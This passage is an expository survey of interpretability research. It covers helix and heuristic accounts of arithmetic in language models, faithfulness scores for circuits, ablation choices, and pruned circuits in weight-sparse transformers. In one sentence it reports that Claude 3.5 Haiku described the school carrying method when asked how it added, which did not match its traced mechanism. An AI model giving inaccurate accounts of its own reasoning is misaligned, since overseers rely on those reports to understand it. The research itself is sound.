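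This is good evidence against calling the internal board a general-purpose model of the game. It is weaker evidence against the earlier intervention results, because fine-tuning measures what a network learns from further training. A network could use the board to choose moves and still rely on other features when it learns an unrelated task.

### Addition on a helix

Researchers faced a similar choice between one algorithm and many heuristics when explaining how language models add. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively.

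In each model, the vector for a number *a* fits a generalized helix, a combination of a straight line and several circles:

helix(*a*) = *C* · [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), …], with *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

where *C* is a fitted matrix. The circle with *T* = 10 encodes the last digit, the one with *T* = 2 encodes whether the number is odd or even, and the line gives its overall size. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add by turning these circles, as in the Clock algorithm for modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for *a* + *b*, and later layers turn it into an answer.

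They tested the helix with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. They ran GPT-J on a different sum, replaced the vector for the first number with the fitted helix for *a*, and measured how much the score of *a* + *b* rose. The helix produced 86% of the effect of the real vector, although it uses only nine functions of *a*. In another test, they kept the most influential 1% of neurons and replaced their inputs with formulas based on the helix. This retained roughly 75% of the performance with the real inputs.

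That second proxy has 27 fitted numbers for each of 4,587 neurons, or about 124,000 in total, so it is much less compact than the algorithm it supports. Kantamneni and Tegmark also couldn't isolate the addition itself, the step that combines two helices into one. The helix for *a* + *b* fitted Llama3.1-8B less well, and they think this model probably uses a modified algorithm.

### Addition by thousands of neurons

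Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a different conclusion about some of the same models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, using all four basic operations and numbers from 0 to 300. They excluded problems whose answer doesn't fit in a single token.

Nikankin and colleagues first identified the attention heads and MLPs that matter most in Llama3-8B and replaced everything else with average activations. This kept 96% of the right answer's score, relative to a model with every component averaged. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough, or 3,200 per operation. They matched 91% of these neurons to simple patterns. For example, one addition neuron responds to results between about 240 and 270, and another responds when a number leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5.

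Accuracy started at about 95%. Removing all neurons of one type reduced it by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit that type's pattern, and by less on other problems. Several patterns apply to each problem, so the remaining neurons often still produce the right answer.

The 96% figure shows that the researchers found the relevant components, but it doesn't show that the neurons follow the rules assigned to them. A neuron counted as a match if the pattern fitted at least 60% of the problems the neuron contributed to most. The researchers also chose the patterns by looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that human preconceptions may have influenced the categories.

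The problems Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, but together the neurons supported the correct answer slightly less. We can therefore use the labels to predict that the right neurons should be active, but not whether the model will answer correctly.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the task. GPT-J got only 23% of additions right in this study. The wider range of numbers is probably one reason, but the prompts were also different. Describing GPT-J as simply adding by the Clock algorithm would overstate its accuracy by 19.5 points in the first study and by 77 points in the second. Kantamneni and Tegmark don't claim that it adds this way for larger numbers, and they found that it represents three-digit numbers differently.

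### The same sum in each account

Take 36 + 59. On the circle with *T* = 10, 36 is at six tenths of a turn and 59 at nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which ends at five tenths, so the last digit is 5. On the circle with *T* = 100, the angles add up to 95 hundredths of a turn. If all four circles count equally, the score for a candidate answer *c* is the sum of cos(2π(95 − *c*)/*T*):

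| Candidate | *T* = 2 | *T* = 5 | *T* = 10 | *T* = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 94 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 85 or 105 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

The straight part of the helix has to rule out 195. Answers that are off by 10 come close to the right one because only the largest circle distinguishes them from it. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected that the model was failing to carry, but answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits required carrying.

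Suppose that three neurons of the kinds Nikankin and colleagues describe each add one point to certain answers. The first supports answers from 80 to 110, the second those ending in 5, and the third those with 9 as the tens digit. The answer 95 gets three points, while 85, 94, 105 and 195 get two each. If the third neuron fails to respond to this sum, 95 ties with 85 and 105, and the heuristics produce the same typical error as the Clock.

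Anthropic published a third account in 2025, based on two-digit sums in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, its researchers traced one path that estimates the total at about 92 and another that computes the last digit, 5, from 6 and 9. Only one number close to 92 ends in 5, so the combined answer is 95. An estimate too far off would again give 85 or 105. When asked how it got the answer, Claude itself gave an over-idealized explanation, describing the school method of carrying the 1.

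| | Helix and Clock | Heuristic neurons | Parallel paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and 70B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Numbers | 0 to 99 | 0 to 300 | Two-digit sums |
| Share explained | About 75% of performance, with formulas in place of neuron inputs (GPT-J) | 96% of the right answer's score, with the real components (Llama3-8B) | No comparable figure, because the account traces individual prompts |
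| Main gap | How the model combines the helices | Why the neurons give too little support on some problems | How far the traced paths apply to other sums |

The accounts overlap. A neuron that reads the circle with *T* = 10 will respond to particular last digits, and Nikankin and colleagues would label it a heuristic. But they regard such periodic features as only part of the mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be one of several methods a model uses together.

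### Telling a rule from a collection of heuristics

School addition relies on a memorized table of one-digit sums, but it works for numbers of any length because it uses the same table for every column. Separate neurons for results from 80 to 110 and from 240 to 270 don't extend to larger numbers in this way. Defenders of the algorithmic reading would have to account for this difference if they replied that enough heuristics add up to an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues also write that heuristics can be enough to predict legal moves in a board game, but that in arithmetic no single heuristic is likely to work for every possible result.

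Neural networks can also learn more than local patterns. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero represents future best moves, and that its output depends on those representations in certain positions. So we can't infer from the heuristics in Othello-GPT what another network has learned.

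Neither accuracy on familiar inputs nor most of the experiments so far can distinguish between the two interpretations. Removing a neuron that responds to last digits should reduce accuracy on a specific group of sums under either one. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix on 80% of the numbers and used it successfully on the rest. This supports a shared representation of numbers but doesn't establish that the model combines them with a single operation.

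For Othello, researchers could remove every training game in which someone captures discs on B4 and C4 by playing A4, while keeping similar captures elsewhere on the board. A network with one general rule should still handle this capture, but one that learns each location separately should fail. Leaving out the opening C5 was a weaker test because the other three openings still provide examples of most local patterns.

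For addition, researchers could move the model's representation of 36 along its internal helix to the position for 37, then test the change with every possible second number, including combinations absent from training. If the model adds with a single operation, every answer should rise by one. If it relies on separate heuristics, the change should work on some sums and fail on others, depending on the ranges and digits its neurons respond to.

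The error rates in this section come from models released between 2021 and 2024. The leading models of 2026 rarely get sums of this size wrong, and they can write out the steps or run a program for longer ones. The accuracy gap on short sums is now close to zero, but these models could be using either one algorithm or a larger set of heuristics.

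## Circuits that score higher than the full language model

Nikankin and colleagues reported a faithfulness score of 96% for arithmetic in Llama3-8B. Faithfulness is the usual measure of how much of a model's performance a circuit recovers. It can exceed 100% because some circuits do better on a task than the full model.

Researchers have studied this most closely on indirect object identification. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and has to continue with "Mary". In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out by hand how GPT-2 small does this. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, and later researchers have used it to test automated methods.

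### From prompts to a circuit

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, describe the usual procedure. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. Since all components share the residual stream, an edge runs from each one to every later one. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. The researcher then takes four steps:

1. Build contrasting prompts. The clean prompt is the sentence about Mary and John. In the corrupted prompt, a third name such as "Sally" replaces the second "John", which makes Mary and John about equally likely answers. The logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", measures how strongly the model favors the right name.
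2. Score the edges. For each edge, run the model on the clean prompt but send the value from the corrupted prompt along that one edge. The more the logit difference changes, the more the edge matters.
3. Keep the edges with the largest effects, ideally 1–2% of the total. They form the circuit.
4. Ablate the rest. Run the clean prompt again with corrupted values on every edge outside the circuit, and measure how much of the logit difference remains.

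Testing 32,491 edges one at a time is slow. A shortcut called edge attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (corrupted value − clean value) × slope

The slope measures how much the loss, here the negative of the logit difference, changes when the receiving component's input changes slightly. Suppose an edge carries 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, and the slope is −0.4. Corrupting the edge should then raise the loss by 0.8, so the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" should shrink by 0.8. This estimate is misleading if the slope is close to zero at the clean value. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the slope over five points between the corrupted and clean inputs, and this produced circuits at least as faithful as those from the single-slope estimate.

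The faithfulness score compares the circuit with the full model:

faithfulness = (m(*C*) − m(∅)) / (m(*M*) − m(∅))

Here *m* is average performance, such as the logit difference, *C* is the circuit, *M* is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. The score is 0 for a circuit that performs no better than the ablated model and 1 for a circuit that matches the full model's average performance.

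In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) report figures that give scores slightly above 1. They selected 40 heads whose activations differed in kind between clean and corrupted prompts, then gave all other heads corrupted activations.

| Heads left intact | Logit difference | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| All 144 (GPT-2 small) | 3.55 | 1 |
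| 40 heads found automatically | 3.62 | 1.01 |
| 26 heads found by hand | 4.11 | 1.08 |
| 40 random heads from outside the automatic circuit | −2.23 | 0.19 |
| None | −3.55 | 0 |

The automatic circuit's score is (3.62 + 3.55) / (3.55 + 3.55) = 1.01. On another task, where the model must end a phrase like "the war lasted from 1741 to 17" with a later year, the hand-found circuit did somewhat worse than GPT-2, scoring 0.95.

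A score above 1 doesn't necessarily mean that the circuit gives more right answers. A logit difference of 3.55 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John", and one of 4.11 makes it about 61 times as likely, but "Mary" is the more likely answer in both cases. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) reports that GPT-2 small got 98.8% or 99.6% of such prompts right, depending on the order of the names. Even a flawless circuit would therefore be more accurate by only about one percentage point. As with modular addition, the simplified version mostly overstates the model's confidence.

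### How a circuit can beat the model

Some components work against the right answer, such as GPT-2's "negative name mover" heads, which lower the logit of "Mary" in this task. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) attributes scores above 1 to the balance between helpful and opposing heads. If a circuit keeps the helpful heads but loses some of the opposing ones, it will favor the right answer more strongly than the model does.

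For example, suppose five components add 3, 2, 1, −1.5 and −0.5 to the logit difference, for a total of 4, and contribute nothing when ablated. Keeping the three most helpful components gives a circuit with a logit difference of 6 and a score of 1.5. Keeping the three with the largest effects in either direction gives 3 + 2 − 1.5 = 3.5 and a score of 0.88. Hanna and colleagues select edges by the size of their effect, whether positive or negative. They note that choosing the most helpful edges would give a better-performing circuit but discard components that matter because they lower performance.

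Hsu and colleagues also look for heads with large effects in either direction, and their method is good at finding the negative name movers. But their published algorithm then prunes the circuit by removing any head without which it performs better. This favors circuits that outperform the model, although the search stops once a circuit's performance is close enough to the model's. (Researchers also prune models trained to have mostly zero weights, where circuits are easier to isolate.)

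Missing opposition may also explain a far higher score. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) studies garden-path sentences, which suggest one structure at first and turn out to have another. In a sentence that begins "After the politician signed the bill", a comma as the next token would make the bill the thing signed, while "was" would make it the subject of a new clause. The researchers measured how much more likely one continuation is than the other under Pythia-70M, a small language model. They built their circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary.

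The circuit for sentences of this type has 65 features and a faithfulness score of 3.48. For sentences such as "The guitarist knew the song", where the song may be what the guitarist knew or the subject of a new clause, another circuit has 155 features and scores 0.20. Hanna and Mueller think the first circuit probably lacks many important features that support the garden-path reading. When they included features with smaller effects, the score moved unevenly toward 1, but getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features, too many to label by hand.

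Both continuations are grammatical, so a score of 3.48 means that the circuit exaggerates a preference, not that it is more accurate. The circuit still correctly identifies some causes of the model's behavior. Pythia's preference reversed when the researchers strengthened the features that detect subjects, switched off those that detect objects and adjusted those that mark the ends of clauses. Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

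### The score depends on the ablation

The hand-found circuit scored 87% in its original evaluation. This test replaced whole heads with their average activations over prompts containing three different names, except at the token positions where the circuit uses those heads. The score was the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, without subtracting a baseline. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, changed details of this test and got very different results for the same circuit.

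| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use activations from one other prompt instead of an average | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Average the replacement activations over more prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts that name John before Mary | Higher than for the reverse order |
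| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

The result for edges is the most worrying, because the hypothesis about GPT-2 specifies particular edges, so a test that ablates edges represents it best. The published test ablated heads and made the circuit look slightly weaker than the model, but ablating edges makes it look stronger. O'Neill and Bui's figures give a different score for the hand-found circuit, which would be 4.11 / 3.55, or 116%, without a baseline.

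Often no single ablation is correct, because different ablations test different things. Replacing activations with zeros removes everything they carry, including the information that the next word should be a name. Replacing them with an average over similar prompts keeps that information, so it tests only how the model chooses between names. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer that they compiled from a known program, so they knew exactly how it worked. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. This edge counts as part of the circuit if the test sets its value to zero, which breaks the program, but not if the test swaps in the value from another prompt, which changes nothing.

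Averages also hide disagreement on individual prompts. Suppose the model has a logit difference of 4 on each of three prompts, and the circuit has 8, 4 and 0. Both average 4, so the score is a perfect 100%, although the circuit's logit difference is twice the model's on the first prompt and favors neither name on the third. In the real circuit, the middle half of the scores for individual prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Such extremes can occur when the model's logit difference is close to zero, because the calculation divides by it. For the same reason, the order of averaging matters. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5 and the circuit's are 3.5 and 2, the ratio of the averages is 122%, but the average of the two ratios is 244%.

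Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average, which is also the aim of adversarial circuit evaluation.

### One circuit for two tasks

A circuit can also get a good score by combining separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues tested this with four tasks: indirect objects, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and has to say what one of the boxes contains. They first found a circuit for each task alone, then mixed 300 prompts from each of two tasks and found a single circuit for the mixture. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges. For addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the scores were:

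| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit and the entity-binding circuit are each nearly useless on the other task's prompts. The mixed circuit handles both tasks because it is mostly a combination of the two. Of its edges, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. But the researcher would see just one circuit with good scores, and anyone who then looked for a single rule behind it would credit Llama with a more general procedure than it has.

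Rai and colleagues found the same pattern in all ten combinations of tasks and models that they tested with their main method, which averages slopes. No mixed circuit scored below 0.46 on either of its tasks. With the simpler shortcut, the pattern appeared in seven of nine combinations. One exception was again addition and entity binding in Llama, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. Mixing doesn't always produce a circuit that works for both tasks, but when it does, the score doesn't indicate a problem.

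### Transfer between variants of a task

A model may also use different mechanisms for different prompts within a single task. Rai and colleagues created 32 variants of their four tasks by changing the number of items, the wording or the kind of name. In GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. They counted a transfer as failed if the transferred circuit scored lower than the target variant's own circuit by more than random sampling could explain.

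| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In one set of entity-binding prompts, the model reads a list of eight objects and boxes, and only the position of the box in question changes. In Qwen, the circuit found on questions about the first box scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the circuit found on questions about the eighth box scored 0.93 on them. (The paper's text gives 0.93 as the first-box circuit's score on its own prompts, but its full table gives 0.80.) A researcher who had studied only the first position might have concluded that Qwen looks up the box by its label, wherever it appears. That rule would probably predict the answers well, since Qwen gets over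 96% right at each position for which the paper reports accuracy, but the first-box circuit doesn't explain how Qwen answers questions about the eighth box.

A borrowed circuit fails the transfer test only if it scores too low. When Rai and colleagues applied the circuit for the eighth box to questions about the first, it scored 1.22, compared with 0.80 for the first box's own circuit, and this counts as a successful transfer. In a more extreme case, the circuit for lists of eight items scored 1.98 on lists of two. Qwen does worse on the short lists and gets only 67.8% of them right, so a circuit with a much stronger preference for the right answer is a poor description of Qwen's behavior there. Overall, 125 of the 817 scores in the study's tables are below 0 or above 1. The counts in the table therefore show how often a circuit kept enough performance on another variant, not how often it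 matched the model.

The best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms is that two circuits each fail on the other's prompts. Four of the seven such cases involve indirect objects. In all three models, the circuits for ordinary names and for labels such as "Person X" failed on each other's prompts. But some of the other failures are small. Qwen's circuit for the eighth position fell 5.9 points short on the fourth position, barely more than the 5.3 points that sampling could explain.

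The two circuits in each of these seven pairs share 30% to 48% of their combined edges. For comparison, two circuits found on separate halves of the same data share only 58%, and two random sets of edges share about 3%. So the mechanisms may be partly the same even where neither circuit transfers.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which edges matter for each one before looking for circuits. This cleanly separated prompts from different tasks and mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

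### When both names appear twice

Researchers had also described a rule for identifying indirect objects. Wang and colleagues' circuit supposedly finds the names in the prompt, removes any that occur more than once and outputs the one that remains. In the original prompt, "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the answer is "Mary".

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues made this rule fail in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) by inserting the sentence "Mary was happy" before the part where John gives something. Both names then appear twice, so the rule removes both and leaves no answer. A harder version adds another sentence containing Mary's name, so a rule that removes only the most repeated name gives the wrong answer, "John". The researchers tested GPT-2 small and the hand-found circuit on 200 prompts of each kind.

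| Times "Mary" occurs | GPT-2's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit divided by GPT-2 | Answer from the named rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.90 | Mary |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.29 | None |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.59 | None, or John |

The circuit and the named rule that supposedly describes it make opposite errors about GPT-2. The rule predicts failure, but GPT-2 still prefers "Mary" to "John" with about 89% confidence when each name appears twice. The circuit overestimates GPT-2's performance when "Mary" appears three times, with a logit difference that corresponds to about 96% confidence, compared with 77% for the full model.

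The circuit scores higher because of how researchers test it. In GPT-2, some heads detect repeated names, and others use this information to turn attention away from them. When both names occur twice, the full model gets a signal to avoid each of them, and one important head divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John". But the original prompts never repeated "Mary", so the circuit includes a path to the repetition detectors only from the second "John", and ablation blocks the corresponding path from "Mary". The circuit therefore gets the signal only for "John", the wrong name, which makes an error unlikely. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after their label for the second mention of the sentence's subject.

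Rai and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. Their circuits don't distinguish between token positions, so they have no special path for the second "John". The circuit they found for GPT-2 on the original prompts scored 0.61 on similar prompts that repeat both names. Since this is a different circuit, the comparison is only suggestive.

Nainani and colleagues then looked for circuits on the new prompts. They found the same 26 heads, plus 10 extra edges from the second "Mary" and another 10 from the third. With these edges, the circuits' logit differences fell to 1.621 and 0.974, a little below the model's. They conclude that the original circuit generalizes surprisingly well. This is a fair claim about which heads GPT-2 reuses, but the original circuit's high scores on the new prompts don't support it, because the ablation produces those scores.

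The expanded circuit also revealed a partial rule missing from the original account. One early head attends mainly to whichever name comes first in the prompt, and GPT-2 does better when that name is the right answer. Name order shouldn't matter to a system that understands who gave what to whom. In Rai and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 was right on only 68.4% of prompts that repeated both names. Saying that "GPT-2 identifies the indirect object" would therefore overstate its accuracy on these prompts by almost 32 percentage points, even though the more specific rule about repeated names understates it.

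## Pruned circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Circuits in ordinary models are hard to isolate because almost every component connects to every later one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by training models with few connections. They found circuits small enough to draw in full and used one to predict inputs that fool the model. But their method of finding circuits can also produce a circuit for a task the model can't do.

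### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

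The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do it. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a single read from or write to the residual stream. These nodes are much smaller than the whole attention heads in the GPT-2 circuit. At the same task loss, the sparse models' circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary dense models that predict code equally well.

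The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP responds to both kinds of opening mark. A second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value, so it finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

### Choosing nodes by optimization

Hanna and colleagues ranked connections by their estimated effect and kept the top ones. Gao and colleagues instead train a mask, which decides for each node *i* whether it stays:

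activation used = *m*(*i*) × (actual activation) + (1 − *m*(*i*)) × (average activation)

Here *m*(*i*) is 1 if a trainable number τ(*i*) is positive and 0 otherwise. The averages come from the model's ordinary training data. With the model's weights fixed, the researchers adjust the τ values to minimize

task loss + λ × (number of nodes kept),

where λ sets the price of each node. A step from 0 to 1 has no useful slope, so they substitute the slope of a smooth curve when they compute the updates. They then keep just enough nodes to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. They also fit a scale and a shift to the circuit's final logits, and they say it's unclear whether this is justified in general.

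This objective rewards the circuit for right answers and small size, not for behaving like the model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that replacing deleted activations with their averages is an imperfect test, and that their circuits fail a stricter one, which would replace them with any values that occur in ordinary text. But they argue that pushing a network into unnatural states should hurt its performance much more often than it helps, so the method is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is. This would be reasonable if the deleted nodes were chosen at random, but an optimizer can search for the rare deletions that help.

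### A circuit that predicts the model's mistakes

The best evidence for the sparse circuits comes from a task in which the model closes a list of numbers. A flat list such as `[1, 2` needs `]`, and the last row of a nested list such as `[[1, 2` needs `]]`. Gao and colleagues describe the circuit as follows:

1. The embedding of `[` marks each opening bracket.
2. An attention head in the third layer attends almost equally to every token, so it computes the average of these marks over the whole text. The result serves as a measure of nesting depth.
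3. A head in the fifth layer applies a threshold to this average and favors `]]` if it is high enough.

An average is a poor substitute for a count, because it also depends on the length of the text and on brackets that have nothing to do with the list. In this simplified, invented example, the model answers `]]` if opening brackets make up more than 15% of the tokens:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's answer | Right answer |
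|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]` |
| Nested list with a long row | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]` | `]]` |

The researchers tried both kinds of trick on their model, and both worked. Unmatched brackets in a code comment made the model close a flat list with `]]`, and a very long nested list made it output `]`. The second failure also occurred in the full model, with no nodes removed, and it closely tracked the strength of the depth signal identified in the circuit.

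Someone who had only seen the model close ordinary lists would probably conclude that it counts nesting depth, and would expect it to succeed on these inputs. The circuit correctly predicts that the model fails. In this case, simplifying the model led to an explanation that implied less ability than the model's behavior on ordinary lists suggested.

The long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that the weakness isn't specific to sparse models. Any model that averages over its input should make the same mistake, so the prediction doesn't confirm every detail of the circuit. The match with the depth signal is more specific evidence. The researchers also removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled two nodes to compensate. They checked that this did little harm but warn that rescaling can hide other computations.

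### A circuit for a nonsense task

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. In one task, the model continues "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and "when mia was at the park," with "she". About 10 nodes were enough to achieve a low loss.

Drori then changed the correct answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that does this with over 95% accuracy. Almost no story continues that way, so the full model should score close to zero, which would make the accuracy gap about +95 points. Anyone who took the circuit as an explanation of the model would wrongly conclude that the model has this ability.

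Training a mask is a form of learning, even though the weights stay fixed. There are about 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes out of 10,000, and an optimizer can search these for a combination that does almost anything. Suppose some nodes raise the logit of "is" after male names and others lower it by the same amount. The two groups cancel in the full model, but if the mask deletes only the second group, the circuit outputs "is" after those names. A researcher who commented on Drori's post reported similar effects in other large networks of components, and recommended letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to ablate.

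The nonsense circuit needed three times as many nodes as the real one, which Drori finds somewhat reassuring. A circuit's size is therefore some evidence of whether the model really does a task, but without a comparison like this one, a researcher wouldn't know that 30 nodes is suspicious.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, ran a similar control on a transformer that classifies images. Zhang trained masks to find circuits that recognize one class, then trained masks on false rules, such as answering "zebra" for pictures of pizza. The circuits learned these rules with 92.9% accuracy on new images, using 19% of the nodes. When Zhang assigned the labels at random, so that there was no rule to learn, accuracy was only 52.5%, near chance. Masks can therefore link a category that the network already distinguishes to the wrong answer, but they can't easily memorize arbitrary labels. This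 is consistent with the nonsense task, since the story model must already tell male names from female ones to choose pronouns.

Circuits for real classes can also outperform the model. Zhang made a version of the image classifier by removing 90% of its weights after training. In this version, circuits trained on the correct labels separated their class from others with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for the model itself. Because these accuracies differ by 7.8 points, circuit and model can have agreed on at most 92.2% of the images.

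### Nodes that change their meaning

The circuit for the ordinary pronoun task has a different problem. It uses one attention head, which in the full model attends strongly from the end of the sentence to the name. In the pruned version, the head attends equally to every token, because the mask has deleted all of its query and key nodes. The circuit still works because the remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so an equal average passes on little besides the name. The full model moves many other values through the same head, so equal attention wouldn't work there. A researcher who studied only the circuit would miss that the head attends selectively to the name in the full model.

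Individual nodes can also change roles. In a circuit for a harder pronoun task, one node is negative on female names and close to zero on everything else, but in the full model it is positive on male names. In a circuit that decides between a period and a question mark, another node identifies questions, but in the full model its activity at the end of a sentence doesn't indicate whether the sentence was a question. These nodes have the same weights in the circuit as in the full model, but their input is different because the mask has removed most of the earlier nodes that normally feed into them.

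Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, found a similar weakness in GPT-2 after removing 30% of its MLP neurons, chosen by weight size. All 26 heads of the circuit for indirect objects remained, but the heads that normally raise the logit of the right name now lowered it, and the model got only 17.7% of prompts right. Finding the same components in two versions of a network is therefore weak evidence that they do the same job in both.

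### Two rules for one pronoun

Drori's harder pronoun task uses prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the answer is "him". During pruning, the two people always had different genders, so two rules give the same answers:

- Output the pronoun that fits the first name.
- Output the pronoun that does not fit the second name.

The two rules disagree on "when leo went to the shop, peter urged". The first gives "him", which is right, and the second gives "her". This is the same situation as with the bracket strings on which counting and nesting agree, except that here the model has already learned a rule and we don't know which one the pruned circuit follows.

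The full model was right on 89% of prompts with different genders and 81% of prompts with the same gender. It must mostly follow the first rule, because the second would fail on every same-gender prompt. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, varying the random starting mask and the order of the data. In 77 runs, the circuit reached the required loss of 0.15, but many of these circuits followed the second rule and gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts. Their accuracy gap is close to −81 points, so they make the model look far less capable than it is.

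The search erred in opposite directions on the nonsense task and in the failed runs, for the same reason. It accepts any small set of nodes that gives the requested answers, whether or not the model uses those nodes that way. It overstates the model's performance when the model wouldn't give the requested answers. In the failed runs, it understated performance because a cruder rule fit the sample equally well. Repeated runs can reveal this second problem, though a single run can't, because circuits that give different answers to new prompts can't all describe the same model.

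### The normalization shortcut

One way in which a few nodes can stand in for many involves layer normalization, the rescaling step left out of the equations at the start. Before each layer and before the final prediction, the network divides the residual stream by its overall size:

normalized vector = *x* / size(*x*)

Suppose 50 nodes each add 1 in the direction that favors the right answer, and the whole vector has size 100. After normalization, the signal is 50/100 = 0.5. A circuit that keeps only five of these nodes has a signal of 5 before normalization. But the mask has also deleted most of the rest of the vector, so its size has dropped to, say, 10. The normalized signal is again 0.5, which makes the five nodes look as effective as all 50.

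To block this shortcut, Drori ran the full model on each prompt, saved the sizes it divides by, and made the pruned model divide by the same sizes. In the example, the circuit's signal would then be 5/100, or 0.05. With this change, circuits needed far more nodes to reach the same loss.

Freezing the sizes had a mixed effect on generalization. It improved the larger model's circuits on same-gender prompts but made the smaller model's circuits worse, which surprised Drori. Drori had tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and reused them in all 100 runs, so a lucky or unlucky choice could have affected every run for a model. Drori still thinks freezing is right in principle, but it doesn't solve the problem by itself.

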